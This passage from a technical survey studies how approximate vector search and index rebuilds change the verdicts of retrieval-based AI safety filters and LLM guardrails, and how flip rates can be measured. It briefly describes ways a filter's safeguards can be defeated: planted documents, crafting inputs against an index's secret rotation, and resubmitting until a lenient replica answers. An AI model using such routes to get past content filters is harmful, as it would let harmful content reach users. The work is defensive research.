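An operator who has only the approximate list also can't rule out that the missing neighbor is an almost exact copy of the input, with enough weight to overturn any result. An unweighted vote doesn't have this problem, since a missing neighbor counts for at most one vote. Capping the weights solves it, but gives near-exact copies less influence. Averaging across layers helps too. If kNNGuard's nine layers had equal weights, a drop of 0.3 at one layer would lower the average by only 0.033.

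### From changed lists to flips

When the decision rule is fixed and only the search has changed, the verdict can't flip unless the list changes. The flip rate, here the share of inputs whose verdicts differ between two conditions, is therefore

$$P(\text{flip})=P(\text{list changes})\times P(\text{flip}\mid\text{list changes})$$

The list here includes both the entries and their distances, because some rules use both. Suppose the list changes for 2% of inputs and 10% of those changes flip the verdict (these numbers are invented). The flip rate is then 0.2%, or 2,000 flips per million inputs.

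Most of these flips would come from borderline inputs. Under the assumptions behind the table of 13-neighbor votes, a single replacement flips a 7–6 vote about a quarter of the time and never flips a wider one. If every changed list had one replacement, a conditional rate of 10%, or 2,000 flips per million, would mean that about 40% of the changed lists had 7–6 votes. If only 4% did, there would be about 200 flips per million.

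Both factors have to be measured on the same inputs. An unusual post's neighbors may be hard for the index to find, and the post may also lie between safe and harmful examples, so list changes and close votes can occur together. An operator who measures list changes on live traffic but tests their effect on typical posts could badly underestimate the flip rate.

The closest measured analogue to a changed vote is from Loh and Lee, who used search results to find the five most common tags among an item's neighbors. With indexes tuned to an average recall of 0.99, the tags differed from those found with exact search for up to 27% of queries. Five tags change more easily than a majority between two labels, because replacing the fifth tag is enough, so 27% is not an estimate for safety filters. But the result shows that a recall of 0.99 doesn't limit changed answers to 1%.

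### Sending close cases to exact search or human review

A filter can check cases within a band around its threshold more carefully. For a 13-neighbor vote, it might accept majorities of 9–4 or wider and send closer votes to exact search. Every copy of the index then gives the same answer for the inputs sent to exact search, apart from rounding differences. A changed list can still flip the verdict by moving an input across the band, but this requires replacing at least three neighbors.

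Exact search takes little computing time when few inputs need it. Loh and Lee measured 165 to 771 milliseconds per query for an exhaustive FAISS search of ten million vectors on one processor thread. If 5% of a million daily posts fell inside the band, the extra searches would take between two and eleven hours of processor time a day. Human review of the same 50,000 posts, at one minute each, would take more than 800 hours. It makes sense to run exact search first and reserve human review for posts that are still close, because the library doesn't clearly determine their verdict.

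A band around a similarity threshold works less well. It catches small errors from compression or rounding, but a search that gets stuck in the wrong region may return a highest similarity of 0.5 when the true one is 0.9. That score falls outside the band, so the input looks clearly safe.

*Beyond Top-K* (Singh and Pandey, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for AI agents that use the OpenSearch database. It combines several signals into a confidence score, including the size of the top score, its gap over the next result and how well the results agree. Depending on the confidence score, the agent acts, adds a caveat, asks for clarification, hands the case to someone else or declines to act. A safety filter could use similar steps, but it would have the same weakness, because signals computed from the returned results don't directly show whether the search missed a neighbor.

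A search method with a guarantee for each query addresses that problem. Loh and Lee's PQR-Search also checks the vectors in groups it does not open, using short codes to rule out those that are too far away. The operator chooses how many misses to allow and the maximum chance, $\delta$, of exceeding that number. For a 13-neighbor vote, the operator could allow two misses and set $\delta$ to 1%. If the filter then accepts only majorities of 9–4 or wider, there is at most a 1% chance that it accepts a majority that exact search would reverse.

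A threshold filter can use a related mode that limits the chance of missing any vector within a chosen distance. Loh and Lee found no misses in 50,000 trials of this mode. In their tag test, PQR-Search and exact search gave different answers in at most 0.04% of trials.

On average, PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned to a recall of 0.99. Its guarantee also assumes that inputs do not depend on the secret random rotation inside the index. Someone who knew the rotation could construct inputs that always fail. An attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt in response to the filter's verdicts may also produce inputs that depend on the rotation. A query that fails by chance can keep failing until the operator rebuilds the index with a new rotation.

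### Combining several indexes

A sender who resubmits the same input may eventually reach the most lenient replica. The filter can avoid this by searching several indexes for every input. Under a threshold rule with exact similarities, it should block if any index finds a match, because extra searches can't create false matches. If each of three indexes misses a matching entry 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it only 0.0125% of the time. A majority vote would allow the input whenever at least two indexes missed the entry, which would happen about 0.7% of the time.

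For a neighbor vote, merging the lists from the different indexes works better than comparing their verdicts. The filter removes duplicates and keeps the $k$ closest entries. These include every true neighbor that any index found, so the merged list has at least as many true neighbors as the best single list. The filter can also send an input to exact search whenever the original lists would produce different verdicts.

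Searching three indexes takes about three times as much work as searching one, and storing each set of links or groups takes extra memory. The benefit depends on how different the indexes are. Identical copies add nothing, and graphs built with different random seeds may all perform poorly on the same queries.

Pairing a graph index such as DiskANN with a grouped one such as ScaNN might help more. In Wang and colleagues' test, DiskANN found no true neighbors for 4.8% of queries, and ScaNN found none for about 0.9%. Both would fail on about 0.04% of queries if their failures were independent, and on about 0.9% at worst, if ScaNN failed only on queries where DiskANN also failed. If the library is small enough for exact search, a single exact scan is simpler than combining indexes.

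### Classifying with each retrieved example separately

The vote bound doesn't apply to a classifier whose input includes retrieved material. Besides the three-neighbor vote, Bates and Gurevych tested a method that adds the label and distance of the nearest stored example to the text of a new post and classifies the combined text. If the nearest example changes, the classifier's input changes, and no simple formula limits the effect on its verdict. The same is true of Class-RAG, which puts four examples into one prompt.

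Running the classifier once for each example and combining the results restores a bound on the effect of a changed list. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a defense, RobustRAG, for systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages. A language model answers the question from each page separately, and for multiple-choice questions the most common answer wins. A bad page can affect only its own vote. If a changed list replaces $j$ pages anywhere in the ranking, the winner stays the same when it leads by more than $2j$ votes, just as in a neighbor vote.

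Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with ten pages each. Llama-2-7B answered 78% correctly, versus 79% when it read all ten pages together. For 69% of the questions, the system was guaranteed to answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one planted page. Changes in an index are milder than this attack because the replacement is an ordinary library entry, not text written to mislead the model.

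A filter can average probabilities instead of counting votes. If a model gives each of $m$ examples a probability of being unsafe, replacing $j$ of them changes the average by at most $j/m$. With ten examples, one replacement changes the average by at most 0.1, so reviewing every case whose average is within 0.1 of the threshold would catch every verdict that one replacement could flip. This holds only if the model gives the same probability each time it processes the same example, and rounding can make that probability vary.

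The extra model calls are short, so ten of them don't take ten times as long. With Mistral-7B, Xiang and colleagues saw the time for multiple-choice questions rise from 0.38 to 0.62 seconds, and slowdowns across all their tasks ranged from 1.16 to 3.65 times. The loss of context can matter more than the delay. Reading the pages in groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy on one short-answer task, but it weakened the guarantee by leaving fewer votes.

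Showing the model one example at a time could seriously weaken a filter like Class-RAG, because the model could no longer compare safe examples with unsafe ones. It may follow each example's label, in which case two safe and two unsafe examples would produce a tie. Pairing each unsafe example with a safe one would preserve the comparison, but with only two pairs, one changed example could still turn agreement into a tie. The filter would need to retrieve more examples to get a useful majority.

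Later defenses try to keep more of the information in the retrieved texts. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG's ways of combining free-form answers lose too much information. Their system also gets a separate answer from each document, but then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favoring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The language model reads those documents together and writes the final answer.

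This is a good way to exclude a planted document that contradicts the rest. It offers less protection against index changes, because an ordinary replacement document that agrees with the majority stays in the set. The model then receives a different combination of texts, and nothing limits how its verdict might change.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated model calls by working with embeddings. It forms small subsets of the retrieved texts, finds one that lies close to more than half of the others, and passes the weighted average of that subset's embeddings to the language model. The paper proves a limit on how far the result can move when a few texts change, provided that more than half of the subsets contain none of the changed texts. With ten texts in subsets of three, 84 of the 120 subsets exclude a single changed text, but only 56 exclude both of two changed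 texts, so the condition holds for one change and fails for two.

The limit applies to how far an embedding can move, so it guarantees an unchanged verdict only if the filter's decision boundary is farther away than the limit. A language model has no known boundary of this kind, so a filter built this way would still need tests of how often its verdict changes.

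## How often language-model classifiers change their verdict when the retrieved text changes

Only experiments can show how often a language model's verdict changes when the text in its prompt changes. The largest such experiment on safety filters added retrieved documents to prompts that had none, which is a much bigger change than replacing one or two entries, as an index rebuild might.

### Adding documents to a harmful request

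*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails, which are filters that classify a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Three were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The other two were OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which received the same classification instructions. The tests concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot answers using documents found by a search. A guardrail in such a system may see the whole prompt, including the documents, instead of only the user's request.

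She and colleagues collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. For each request, they used BM25, a keyword-based search method, to retrieve five passages from 27.9 million in English Wikipedia. Each guardrail classified the request alone and then with the passages. To test output checks, they had eight language models answer the requests, producing 54,179 responses. The guardrails judged each response without the passages and then with them.

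Averaged over the five guardrails, adding the passages flipped 10.9% of input verdicts and 8.4% of output verdicts. The rates ranged from 3% to 24% for inputs and from 5% to 15% for outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail on inputs but the least stable on outputs, so an operator can't assume that a filter tested in one role will behave the same way in the other.

Most of the flips were mistakes. On average, 72% of a guardrail's input flips changed a correct "unsafe" to "safe", and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Since every request was harmful, that rise equals the share of verdicts that became wrong minus the share that became right. Those shares must have been about 9.1% and 1.8%, so about 83% of all input flips were mistakes. The 72% average is lower because it weights each guardrail equally, and Llama Guard 4, which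 flipped most often, was wrong in about 90% of its flips. The responses had no correct labels, so She and colleagues labeled 150 of the output flips by hand and found that 64% were mistakes.

The passages flipped about 14% of input verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests from test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, but only a third of those flips were mistakes. The passages pushed verdicts toward "safe" for both harmful and harmless requests. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with harmless content, or may default to "safe" when the prompt becomes more complex. A library that contains harmful examples might not have this effect.

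### How much depends on which documents

A single retrieved passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When GPT-oss-20B checked outputs, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The other guardrails' flip rates on outputs rose by at most 1.5 percentage points as passages were added. For some guardrails, extra passages made flips on inputs more likely to be mistakes. For Llama Guard 4, the share of input flips that were mistakes rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

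Random Wikipedia passages also caused many flips. Using them instead of retrieved passages lowered the flip rate in output checks by only 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the guardrails. In input checks, it lowered the rate for three guardrails and raised it for two. The researchers also replaced BM25 with Contriever, an embedding model, and searched its vectors with an exact FAISS index. Flip rates fell for all five guardrails on inputs and for four on outputs, but many flips remained. None of these tests used approximate search.

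They also always compared a verdict reached with documents to one reached without them. Index variation produces two slightly different sets of documents, and the published figures put only loose limits on how often verdicts differ between two sets. Suppose one set flips a share $a$ of the original verdicts and another flips a share $b$. As a verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", the share $d$ that differs between the two sets must satisfy

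$$|a-b|\;\le\; d\;\le\; a+b$$

For GPT-oss-20B, the share $d$ of verdicts that differ between one retrieved passage and eight is between 3.1% and 27.9%. It is 3.1% if the eight passages flip every verdict that the single passage flips, and 27.9% if they flip none of the same verdicts. Replacing one of five passages would probably change fewer verdicts than going from one passage to eight, but the results don't show how many fewer.

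A second difference is that the guardrails were supposed to ignore the retrieved passages, whereas a retrieval-grounded filter like Class-RAG is supposed to use its examples. When She and colleagues told the guardrails to disregard retrieved text, flips fell for three of the five on inputs and for all five on outputs, although mistakes made up a larger share of the input flips for four guardrails. A retrieval-grounded filter can't follow that instruction without ignoring the examples it is meant to use. It could use their other remedy, more reasoning before the verdict, but this lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, and GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases.

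### Reversing the labels in Class-RAG's library

Class-RAG is a filter that does rely on its examples. Chen and colleagues relabeled every safe entry in its main library as unsafe and every unsafe entry as safe, removed the explanations, and ran the test prompts again. The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 8,142 safe prompts (99.49%), but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 1,115 of the 9,076 unsafe prompts (12.29%).

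After the reversal, Class-RAG still retrieved the same four examples, two with each label, but each example now had the opposite label. For safe prompts, the model seems to match the input to the most similar examples and assign it their label. Chen and colleagues also removed the explanations and did not test that change separately, so it may have contributed to the result.

They say the verdicts on unsafe prompts resisted change because Llama 3's safety training left the model with its own memory of unsafe content. The test prompts also resembled the classifier's fine-tuning data, and a version without retrieval ranked them perfectly. But this was also true of the safe prompts, whose verdicts changed anyway, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

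A missed neighbor is a far milder change. If a filter took the four closest examples from one mixed library, a miss could shift the balance from three unsafe and one safe to two of each. Class-RAG searches for safe and unsafe examples separately, so only another unsafe example can replace a missed unsafe one, and the balance stays at two of each.

The closest match can still change. One prompt in Class-RAG's training data describes a surgeon guiding a scalpel through delicate tissue. The first unsafe example retrieved for it has almost the same wording, and the first safe example also describes a surgeon using a scalpel. If the index missed that unsafe example, the best remaining match might be a safe one, and the reversal test suggests that the model could follow it and classify the prompt as safe. The quality of the retrieved examples can also change. In another published prompt, one of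 the unsafe examples has what looks like a software error message in place of its explanation.

The retrieved examples probably matter most for unfamiliar inputs. On I2P++, a set of image-generation prompts unlike the training data, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.229 with the main library to 0.791 after Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples from similar sources. A search that missed those examples would lose much of the gain. Chen and colleagues' reversal test used familiar prompts, so it may understate how easily an unsafe verdict changes on new kinds of content.

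### Verdicts that change when the text does not

A language model can also change its verdict on an identical prompt, for the numerical reasons described earlier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured this in models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. Ayyagari fixed the model version, set the temperature to zero (so the model always picks the most probable token) and ran every comparison ten times. The table gives the chance that two runs of the same comparison disagree, averaged over two standard sets of prompts.

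| Judge | Arena-Hard, 5,000 comparisons | AlpacaEval 2, 8,050 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The instability was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time. These disagreements were almost invisible in the overall results, because no candidate model switched between beating and losing to the reference in any judge's totals.

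These judges' task may be noisier than safety filtering. They could declare a tie, which gave them a third verdict to switch to. Unlike Class-RAG, they also wrote an explanation before deciding, so an early change in wording could affect the verdict. However, Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored answers, and any reuse would make the measured rates too low.

Newer models also give inconsistent labels. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked models whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements, with "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine" as the possible labels. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times in one day to 14 commercial deployments, each a single model on one provider's service. The chance that two runs gave different labels ranged from zero to 13.7%, and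 was highest for GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure. Many of these services rejected or ignored a temperature of zero, so some of the variation probably came from random sampling. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave stable labels within each day, but one or two labels changed between the first day and the second, which an operator would miss by repeating a test only within one session.

She and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of their flips may be noise. Noise should turn "unsafe" into "safe" about as often as the reverse, because two identical runs are interchangeable. Only about 1.8% of the input verdicts moved toward "unsafe", so noise can explain at most roughly 3.6 points of the 10.9% that flipped. The retrieved passages must account for the other 7.3 points. The effect of an index rebuild would be much harder to separate from noise this way, because there is no obvious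 reason a rebuild would push verdicts in one direction.

### When the model chooses what to search for

Some filters let a language model decide whether to search and what to search for, which adds variation before the index receives a query. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured this variation in an Adobe system that answers questions about product documentation. Its agent chooses the search terms and when to stop searching. They asked each of 739 questions ten times, keeping the model, settings and document collection fixed.

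The agent found the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. Each question has 45 pairs of runs, or 33,255 pairs in total, and the answers differed in substance in 8,092 of them, about 24%. Gupta and colleagues traced each differing pair to the first step at which the two runs acted differently. That step was the search in 43.9% of cases. The most common cause, behind 20.1% of differing pairs, was that the agent sent a different number of searches in the first round. One run might split a question about usage reports into four searches and another into three.

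In another 18.0% of the pairs, the two runs issued essentially the same searches, or none at all, but produced different answers. These included 185 direct contradictions. For example, the system told the user in one run that production sandboxes could be reset with caution, and in the other run that they could not be reset.

The study shows that an agent's choices can cause a lot of variation when the collection is fixed, but it did not measure how much of the variation came from the index. The tracing method compared the wording of the searches, not the documents they returned. If the index had returned different documents for the same query in two runs, the method would probably have counted the pair among the 18.0%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to random sampling in the language model, which fits the many differences in search plans.

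In Spider-Sense, the filter looks things up only after the agent notices a risk. If the agent notices the risk in one run but not in the next, the verdict could change even with an exact index. Class-RAG avoids this problem by running the same searches for every prompt.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the ANN index and records a safety filter's verdicts. How often a verdict flips when an index replaces one or two of the examples behind it therefore remains unclear. Wang and Tallent rebuilt indexes and compared the documents they returned, but did not pass them to a classifier. She and colleagues recorded safety verdicts but made a much larger change to the text. Lu and colleagues came closer with CaseLaw, a working moderation filter, but its neighbor lists changed because the posts were reworded.

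The closest available evidence comes from Suzuki, who ran the same document-assessment system on two types of GPU. The system used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, to read the six passages that best matched each requirement. Suzuki configured the model so that repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical output. Between the two types, the retrieved passages differed for 126 of 776 assessments, and 34 labels changed.

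| Retrieved passages after the GPU change | Assessments | Labels changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 650 | 30 | 4.6% |
| Different | 126 | 4 | 3.2% |

Labels changed no more often when the passages differed than when they were identical, so nearly all of the changes could have come from the language model's arithmetic. But the sample was small, and four changes among 126 assessments are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The search was also exact rather than approximate. Some passages differed because the text recognition software read scanned pages differently on the new GPU, and altering a few characters is a smaller change than replacing a passage. The labels concern regulatory compliance, where missing evidence may lead to "Cannot determine".

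*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) measured how a large change in the retrieved text affected a question-answering system. The system searched first one part of a web collection and then all seven, and its language model answered each of 400 questions twice under each condition. Answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time between conditions and 10.9% of the time between repeats under the same condition, so the change in the collection added about ten percentage points. If the seven parts were equal in size and similar in content, only about one of the eight documents retrieved in the first search would have been retrieved again in the second. A missed neighbor should have a smaller effect, though open-ended answers can differ in many more ways than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

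Subtracting repeat disagreement, as Ning did, is also useful for safety filters. Without this step, about half of the disagreement in this test would have looked like an effect of the larger collection. Accuracy alone would have understated the effect, because it fell by only 1.5 points while 40 of the 400 questions changed from one repeatable answer to another.

Simulated search errors suggest that replacing true neighbors with slightly more distant ones does little harm on average. *ANN Search* lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 by swapping true neighbors for the next-closest entries. On four sets of labeled images, the share of the 100 retrieved neighbors with the correct label fell by at most 5.7%. When a language model answered from ten retrieved passages, its scores also barely changed. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*,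 by contrast, Muthyam (2026) replaced 10% to 30% of the retrieved passages with random ones, and answers became steadily worse.

The first of these tests resembles what happens when an index narrowly misses a neighbor, and the second is closer to what happens when a graph search ends in the wrong region. Neither test's results show how many individual verdicts changed, and an average can stay stable even when many verdicts change.

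Suzuki also found that rebuilding Elasticsearch's default vector index from the same vectors changed the results for 3 of 33 queries, and that hnswlib gave repeatable results at its default search depth only when one thread inserted the vectors in a fixed order. Suzuki did not report labels for the changed results. If the model had judged those three lists, a flip rate of 3% would most likely have produced no changed label. If 3 in 33 queries return changed results and 3% of those changes flip the label, observing ten flips would take about 3,500 queries.

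## How to measure decision flip rates

To measure how often index changes flip a filter's verdicts, an operator can run the same inputs through several versions of the index and compare the verdicts. Each measure needs an exact definition, because two teams that both report a flip rate of 2% may have counted different things.

### Four ways to count flips

Suppose a team tests $n$ inputs. Let $e_i$ be the verdict on input $i$ with exact search and $v_i$ the verdict with an approximate index. The flip rate against exact search is the share of inputs on which they differ:

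$$F_{\text{exact}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i\neq e_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the filter can also send inputs to human review, review counts as a third verdict.

The flip rate against exact search measures how often the approximation changes a verdict, but not whether the verdicts are repeatable. If every build of an index misses the same harmful example, the filter wrongly allows the same prompt every time. That prompt counts as a flip, although no two builds disagree about it.

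To measure repeatability, the team runs each input $R$ times, for example on $R$ separate builds, and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. If $a$ runs block the input and the rest allow it, its pairwise flip rate is

$$f_i=\frac{a(R-a)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If a filter blocks an input in seven of ten runs and allows it in three, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so $f_i$ is about 47%. If there are three possible verdicts and they occur $a$, $b$ and $c$ times, $ab+ac+bc$ pairs disagree. The average of $f_i$ over all inputs, $F_{\text{pair}}$, estimates the chance that two runs disagree on a randomly chosen input.

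A few inputs that flip often can produce the same average as many that flip rarely. Ayyagari therefore splits the average into the waver fraction $W$, the share of inputs whose verdict changes at least once, and the conditional intensity $C$, the average flip rate among those inputs:

$$F_{\text{pair}}=W\times C$$

The waver fraction and the conditional intensity both depend on the number of runs, $R$. An input that the filter blocks on 95% of builds has a 23% chance of wavering in five runs, 40% in ten and 64% in 20, but its expected pairwise flip rate is 9.5% regardless of $R$. Conditional intensity tends to fall as runs are added. If every possible split of verdicts among the wavering inputs is equally common, conditional intensity is 50% with five runs, 41% with ten and 37% with 20. Two filters' waver fractions are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same $R$.

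When one condition serves as a reference, such as exact search, each flip also has a direction. A flip from block to allow may let harmful content through, while a flip from allow to block may stop a legitimate user. If the inputs have trusted labels, the team can also split flips by correctness. She and colleagues call a flip negative if a correct verdict becomes wrong and positive if a wrong one becomes correct. For a filter with two verdicts,

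$$\text{change in error rate}=F_{\text{negative}}-F_{\text{positive}}$$

Equal rates of negative and positive flips therefore leave accuracy unchanged.

### Why recall and list overlap cannot replace flip rates

It is easier to compare neighbor lists than verdicts, because this requires no classifier. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity of two lists $A$ and $B$, the number of entries they share divided by the number that appear in either:

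$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of 13 neighbors that differ in one entry have a Jaccard similarity of 12/14, or 0.86. That single difference can flip a 7–6 vote but not a 10–3 vote.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. For lists of length $k$, a version scaled so that identical lists score 1 is

$$\text{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{k}}\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

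Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ entries of each list, and $p$ controls how quickly the weights fall. With $p=0.9$ and 13 neighbors, replacing the last neighbor lowers the score to 0.997 and replacing the first lowers it to 0.67, even though an unweighted vote gives both neighbors equal weight.

Average recall hides which queries fail, so Wang and colleagues propose reporting the share of queries whose recall reaches a chosen floor, which they call Robustness-δ@K. In their question-answering test, the ScaNN index with an average recall of 0.90 gave answers as accurate as DiskANN with 0.96. *ANN Search* objects that users have to choose the floor separately for each dataset. For a voting filter, the decision rule can supply the floor. A filter that accepts only 13-neighbor majorities of 9–4 or wider can tolerate two missed neighbors, so its natural floor is 11/13.

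A single build doesn't show whether the same queries would fail on the next one. Loh and Lee therefore tested each query on several indexes with independent random rotations and calculated a confidence bound on its failure rate. A flip test should also use repeated builds. Even then, per-query recall doesn't account for the neighbors' labels or how close the vote was. Saving the neighbor lists during a flip test still helps explain why a verdict changed.

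### An experiment that varies one part of the index at a time

The team draws inputs from real traffic, computes each embedding once and saves it. It also keeps the library's entries and labels, the decision rule and the classifier version fixed. An exact search with the saved embeddings provides the reference lists. The team then builds the index about ten times under each condition.

| Condition | What changes |
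|---|---|
| Plain rebuild | Nothing: same seed, order and software, one thread |
| Seed | The random seed |
| Insertion order | The order of the entries |
| Threads | Several threads build the index instead of one |
| Library | Another package, with matching settings |
| Precision | The number format of the stored vectors |
| Search depth | The length of the search list |
| All together | Everything above except search depth |

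The plain rebuild checks the setup. If its lists differ, something the team has not controlled is changing. For the seed test, the team needs to confirm that the package uses the seed it receives, since some packages hard-code their own.

The insertion orders tested should include the operator's own order as well as random ones. Martinico and colleagues found that, to reach the same accuracy, hnswlib needed about 1.4 times as many distance calculations when the text collection was inserted in file order as when it was shuffled. An experiment that used only shuffled orders would miss this difference. The thread test needs repeated builds with the same seed and order, because thread timing can change the graph each time.

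In the library test, running every package with the same settings isolates the effect of the software. A second run with each package's defaults shows what would happen if someone switched packages without matching the settings. The precision test changes only how the index stores vectors. Changing the embedding model's number format would change the saved embeddings, so it belongs in a separate test.

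The combined condition is necessary because the factors' separate effects don't always add up to their joint effect. Suppose a new seed replaces one neighbor behind an 8–5 vote to block, and a new insertion order replaces another. Either change alone leaves at least a 7–6 majority to block, but both together can reverse the vote to 6–7. Testing each factor separately would show no flips for that input.

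Suzuki ran the closest existing version of the index part of this experiment, using 4,977 text passages and 33 saved query embeddings. The test varied hnswlib's search list from 10 to 500 entries. With lists of 100 or more, every rebuild returned the same results as the first build and matched exact search. So if flips disappear as the search list grows, missed neighbors probably caused them.

A freshly built index may also perform better than one that has been in use for months. Loh and Lee took an hnswlib index tuned to an average recall of 0.99 and replaced 10% of its vectors five times. The share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 11.1% to 16.7%. The team should therefore also test a copy of the live index.

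### Subtracting the classifier's own noise

A language-model classifier can give different verdicts on the same neighbor list, so the team also has to measure how often this happens. The team saves the list from each build and runs the classifier on it at least twice.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used a similar control. They asked language models to judge whether AI agents had followed a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Each model judged every case three times with the original wording. They treated disagreement among those runs as noise and subtracted its rate from the flip rate after rewording.

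Without the correction for rerun noise, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable model. It changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded, but its verdicts also changed on 6.8% of identical reruns, so its excess flip rate was only 1.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had a noise rate of 1.1% and an excess flip rate of 7.6%. Using six reruns instead of three changed the noise estimates by at most 0.4 percentage points.

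For a retrieval test, the team should measure noise under both conditions it compares. Suppose the classifier blocks an input with probability $p$ when it reads the list from one build and $q$ when it reads the list from another. Two runs on different lists disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs on the same list disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of those two noise rates leaves

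$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

Suppose the classifier flags a request with probability $p=0.7$ given one retrieved list and $q=0.9$ given another. Runs on different lists disagree 34% of the time, and repeated runs on the same list disagree 30% of the time, averaged over the two lists, so the excess is 4 percentage points. If the classifier has no noise, both probabilities are 0 or 1, repeated runs never disagree, and the excess is the ordinary flip rate.

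Weng and colleagues subtracted only the noise under the original condition. In this example, that would give 34% minus 42%, or −8%, which is negative because the second list makes the classifier steadier. This may help explain some of their negative estimates, such as −0.8% for GPT-5.6-sol, although sampling error could also produce them.

Small shifts in the blocking probability are hard to see because the difference is squared. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only one percentage point to the disagreement rate. If the classifier outputs a probability, as Class-RAG does, the team should compare the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

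The repeats should run in the same session as the main test, with the conditions mixed together. When Weng and colleagues collected reruns at a later date, the noise rate rose from 0.7% to 2.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.1% to 4.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The team should also turn off response caching. If the provider lets users disable caching, Ayyagari advises against adding a random string to each prompt, because the string could change the verdict.

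Researchers measuring flip rates need to state how they count malformed answers. Gemini 3 Flash often returned such answers in the policy test, and counting each one as a flip raised its excess flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%, so Weng and colleagues reported both figures.

### How much evidence the runs provide

Testing 1,000 inputs on ten builds produces 45,000 pairs of verdicts, but pairs from the same input are not independent. The verdict on an input near the threshold may flip on many builds, while the verdict on a clear one never does. Suppose 10% of inputs get inconsistent verdicts and each of those has a pairwise flip rate of about 40%, for an overall rate of 4%. Treating every pair as independent would give a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. Treating each input as one independent unit gives about 0.38 points, four times as large. If the inputs include many variants of one jailbreak,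 those variants are not independent either, and the team should treat them as one unit.

Builds add their own uncertainty, because a badly connected graph can affect many inputs at once. A bootstrap can account for both sources. The team repeats these steps about 10,000 times:

1. Draw as many inputs as in the original sample, with replacement.
2. Draw as many builds as in the original experiment, with replacement.
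3. Recalculate the flip rate, leaving out pairs that compare a build with itself.

The middle 95% of the resampled flip rates gives an approximate 95% interval. The resampling has to keep all results from an index build together because all inputs share that build. Ayyagari's bootstrap instead draws a run separately for each prompt, which suits separate calls to a language model.

McNemar's test checks whether flips go mostly in one direction. Suppose that, compared with exact search, one build turns $b=18$ blocks into allows and $c=6$ allows into blocks. The test statistic is

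$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{12^2}{24}=6$$

With so few flips, an exact calculation is better. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.3% of the time, so this build probably makes the filter more lenient. The test ignores inputs that did not flip and does not measure the flip rate. A build with 500 flips in each direction would have a statistic of zero. The team should apply the test to one build at a time, since pooling ten builds could count the same input ten times.

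A test that finds no flips still leaves room for some. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 2,000 inputs flips, the flip rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 flips in a million inputs. Running those 2,000 inputs on ten builds does not make them 20,000 independent inputs. The same formula applies to a single disputed post tested on several builds. If ten random builds all give the same verdict, up to 26% of future builds could still disagree.

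Detecting small effects takes large samples, especially when the classifier is noisy. Weng and colleagues' planning formula gives 185 inputs for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of five percentage points over a 5% noise rate. Detecting an excess of 0.2 points over a 1% noise rate would take about 20,500 inputs.

### Sampling near the threshold
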